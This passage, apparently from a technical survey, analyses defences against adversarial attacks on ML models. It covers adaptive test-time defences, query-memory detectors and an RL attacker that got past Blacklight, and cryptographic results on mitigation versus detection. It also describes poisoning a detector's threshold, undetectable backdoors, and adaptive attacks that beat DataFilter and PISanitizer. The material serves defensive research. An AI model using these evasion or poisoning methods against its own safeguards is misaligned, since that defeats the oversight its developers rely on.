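A defender can also adjust to each input as it arrives, to try to avoid being a fixed target. Some defences alter an image to remove the attack before classifying it. Others adjust the classifier, for example by changing its weights or the values passing between its layers. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine such defences against attackers who knew exactly how each one worked.

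The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for five of the nine. The budget is 8/255 except in the last row, where it is 2/255.

| What the defence does with each image | Computing needed, relative to the classifier alone | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy in the new tests | Accuracy of the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes it through a layer designed to settle into stable states | 2 times | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
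| Cleans it with the help of other images | 407 times | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Cleans it with a generative model | 176 times | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Cleans it using an extra task that the network learned in training | 518 times | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Corrects the values between the classifier's layers | 59 times | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0% |

The developers of all nine defences had overestimated them. Four of the defences made an already robust classifier slightly weaker. The generative model added real protection to a classifier that had none, but adversarial training gives more protection and needs no extra computing when the classifier runs.

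The first row also shows how a flawed test can overestimate robustness. The defence's developers tested it by attacking the underlying classifier with AutoAttack and running the resulting images through the full defence. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it failed often because the classifier was already robust, so most of the test images were unaltered. This test gave 60.9% accuracy. Croce and colleagues instead altered every image as harmfully as they could, which brought accuracy down to 52.2%.

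These defences respond to each input, but they follow the same procedure every time and store nothing from earlier attacks. An attacker who knows the procedure can run it while preparing the attack. Croce and colleagues tested only image classifiers and still thought the approach promising, but their results don't support the idea that waiting for the input is enough by itself.

### When both sides learn

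*The Adaptive Arms Race* studies a defence that remembers earlier queries. The attacker sees only the system's final answers. Such an attacker usually starts with an input that already gets the wrong class and moves it towards the original as long as the class stays wrong.

In the three-input example, the original is (1, 1, 0.5), which scores 0.5 and counts as positive. An attacker might start from (0, 1, 0), which scores -2 and counts as negative. Moving halfway to the original gives (0.5, 1, 0.25), which scores -0.75, and halving the distance again gives (0.75, 1, 0.375), which scores -0.125. The next step, (0.875, 1, 0.4375), scores about 0.19 and is positive, so the boundary lies between the last two points. Successive queries become more alike, and a defence that stores them can detect this.

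The defence can then reject the query or deliberately give a false answer. If it labels the point (0.75, 1, 0.375) positive, the attacker will place the boundary too far from the original and settle for a larger change than necessary. A false answer also hides from the attacker that the defence has detected the attack. But it only changes what the attacker learns and doesn't help the defence make correct decisions for anyone else. A harmless user mistaken for an attacker gets a wrong answer with no warning, which may be worse than a refusal.

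*The Adaptive Arms Race* treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game and trains both sides with reinforcement learning. The attacker learns how far to move at each step and how to disguise its queries, while the defender learns how to respond to them. In tests on image classifiers, the trained attacker got past *Blacklight*, the detector that compares queries across accounts, without the signal an earlier attack had needed, which showed when the detector had raised an alarm. The paper's own defence withstood that earlier attack completely.

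The paper concludes that such active defences are a necessary addition to a hardened model, but that attackers who learn will get past any defence that stays fixed. One reason it gives for the first point is that a model can't revise its decision boundary during an attack. That is a good argument for a separate component that responds within seconds, but it doesn't rule out retraining the model over the following weeks, as the developers of Gemini and Atlas do.

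### A task where answering works and detecting does not

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two approaches in a three-step game. A trainer publishes a model, an attacker studies it and sends an input, and the defender responds. The defender can flag the input under either approach. If it doesn't, it lets the published model's answer stand in defence by detection, but works out a new answer in defence by mitigation.

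Both kinds of defence must meet three conditions. The published model rarely makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the defender rarely flags those inputs. When the attacker sends an input, the defender almost always flags it or answers it correctly.

For classification, a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A defender with a detector can meet the definition of mitigation by returning the published answer together with the detector's flag. Conversely, a defender with a mitigation can build a detector by running the mitigation and flagging the input if the new answer differs from the published one. This works because only one class is correct, so a wrong published answer must differ from a correct new one.

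Tramèr's theorem makes a similar comparison, but his robust classifier may take far too long to run. These conversions need little extra computing and place no limit on how much the attacker can change the input. However, Gluch and Goldwasser's definition of mitigation counts a flag as a success, so a mitigation built from a detector still only refuses to answer, while Tramèr's classifier has to answer every time.

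In generative tasks, such as writing text, two different answers can both be correct, so a disagreement between them no longer means that one is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task that a defender can protect by mitigation but not by detection.

The task depends on digital signatures that nobody can forge, and each training example supplies new ones. A question at level k comes with a proof that k signatures exist. A correct answer must prove that at least k + √k exist (rounding the square root down), and it can then serve as a question. A model trained with 110 signatures can answer every question up to level 100, because 100 + 10 = 110. Ordinary questions are nearly always at low levels, so the model makes few mistakes in normal use.

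An attacker can start with a question at level 1 and keep sending the model's answers back to it as new questions. If each answer only just meets the requirement, the levels rise through 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 and so on, reaching 106 after 22 answers. The model can't answer a question at that level, because it would need 116 signatures.

The proofs don't reveal the signatures behind them, so an attacker with few training examples can't produce a question above level 110. The defender can answer even that question after collecting ten more signatures, because 110 + 10 = 120. In general, a defender who trained on K examples needs only about √K fresh ones.

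The task hides each question's level, because otherwise a detector could flag every high-level question. Half of the ordinary questions are encrypted in a way that lets a computer work on them without reading them, and the attacker encrypts the high-level question too. The defender can still compute a correct encrypted answer, but a detector can't tell the high-level question from an ordinary encrypted one, even with many more examples than the model had in training. Flagging every encrypted question would flag half of the ordinary ones.

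The later version, by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, adds a similar task in which the scarce resource is computing time. Each level represents one more step in a long calculation that extra processors can't speed up much. After the input arrives, a defender who used a million steps in training needs on the order of a thousand more to continue the calculation from the point given in the question. A defender who fixed the answers beforehand can't do this, because they didn't know where the attacker's question would start.

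These results reverse the supposed trade-off. The defence that gives correct answers succeeds because it can use fresh data or computing time, while the alarm fails. But the tasks are artificial, and the results assume that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including the special encryption and the proofs that reveal nothing. The game also stops after one answer. If it continued, the attacker could send back the answer at level 120 as a new question, and the defender would need ten more signatures to reach 130, so even this defender would have to keep updating.

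### Updates that contain the attacker's data

Attackers can poison any defence that learns from the inputs it receives, and a detector's threshold is an easy target. In the earlier example of an update, the defender accepted ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless prompts, which put the threshold at 0.91. Suppose the real attack scores 0.93, so the detector catches it. If the defender takes the harmless prompts from recent traffic, an attacker can submit 50 prompts, only about 0.5% of the sample, that are harmless but worded much like the attack. If these score 0.95, the defender has to raise the threshold above 0.95 to stay within the limit, and the real attack then gets through.

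An attacker can also report ordinary requests as attacks, so that the next version of the detector blocks them. Poisoned data can do more harm in a model than in a detector, because it can change what the model does as well as what it refuses.

Defenders can limit how much data comes from each account, check new versions against a fixed, trusted set of examples, and have people review the data. These precautions take time. If F is 30 days, three days of review raise P from two days to five, so the system is vulnerable 14% of the time instead of 6%. Generating attacks in-house, as Google and OpenAI do, gives outsiders less influence over the training data, but the developers' own attackers may miss methods that outsiders find.

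Someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that they can trigger later. Gluch and Goldwasser cite a proof that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a malicious trainer can plant one that nobody can detect by querying the model. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues study how to remove backdoors without detecting them. Gluch and Goldwasser explain that such a defence can rely on a property of the correct rule when that rule is linear or a low-degree polynomial.

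The three-input classifier's score is linear, so for any r, the score of x equals the score of x + r minus the score of r. To score x = (1, 1, 0.5), a defender might pick r = (0.3, -0.2, 0.4) at random. The model scores r at 1.9 and x + r at 2.4, and the difference is 0.5, the correct score for x. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x is unlikely to work. This method corrects the answer without raising an alarm, but no rule this simple describes a good email or a safe turn of the steering wheel.

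### Detecting first and correcting afterwards

Some of the systems described earlier detect an attack and then act, such as Lee and colleagues' grid agent, which switches to another policy when its rewards fall short. This makes false alarms less harmful. Suppose a defender can tolerate failing one ordinary task in 1,000. If the system refuses every flagged input, the detector can flag only 0.1% of ordinary inputs. If flagged inputs instead go to a second system that handles 95% of the ordinary ones properly, the detector can flag 2% of ordinary inputs, because only 5% of that 2%, or 0.1% of the total, will fail. The defender can therefore set a more sensitive threshold and catch more attacks.

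Correction can also fail where a refusal would have been safe. If the detector catches 90% of attacks and the second system handles 80% of those correctly, the combined system acts correctly in 72% of attacks. It misses 10%, and in the other 18% it detects the attack but responds wrongly. A detector that only refused would have blocked those 18%. The second system should therefore be able to refuse when its confidence is low, if refusing is safe.

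Developers can update the two parts at different speeds. When a new attack appears, they can first train the detector to recognise and refuse it. Once they have taught the second part how to respond, the system can go back to acting on such inputs. Attackers can still target either part. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the adaptive attack often succeeded against DataFilter and PISanitizer, two defences that let the system continue its task.
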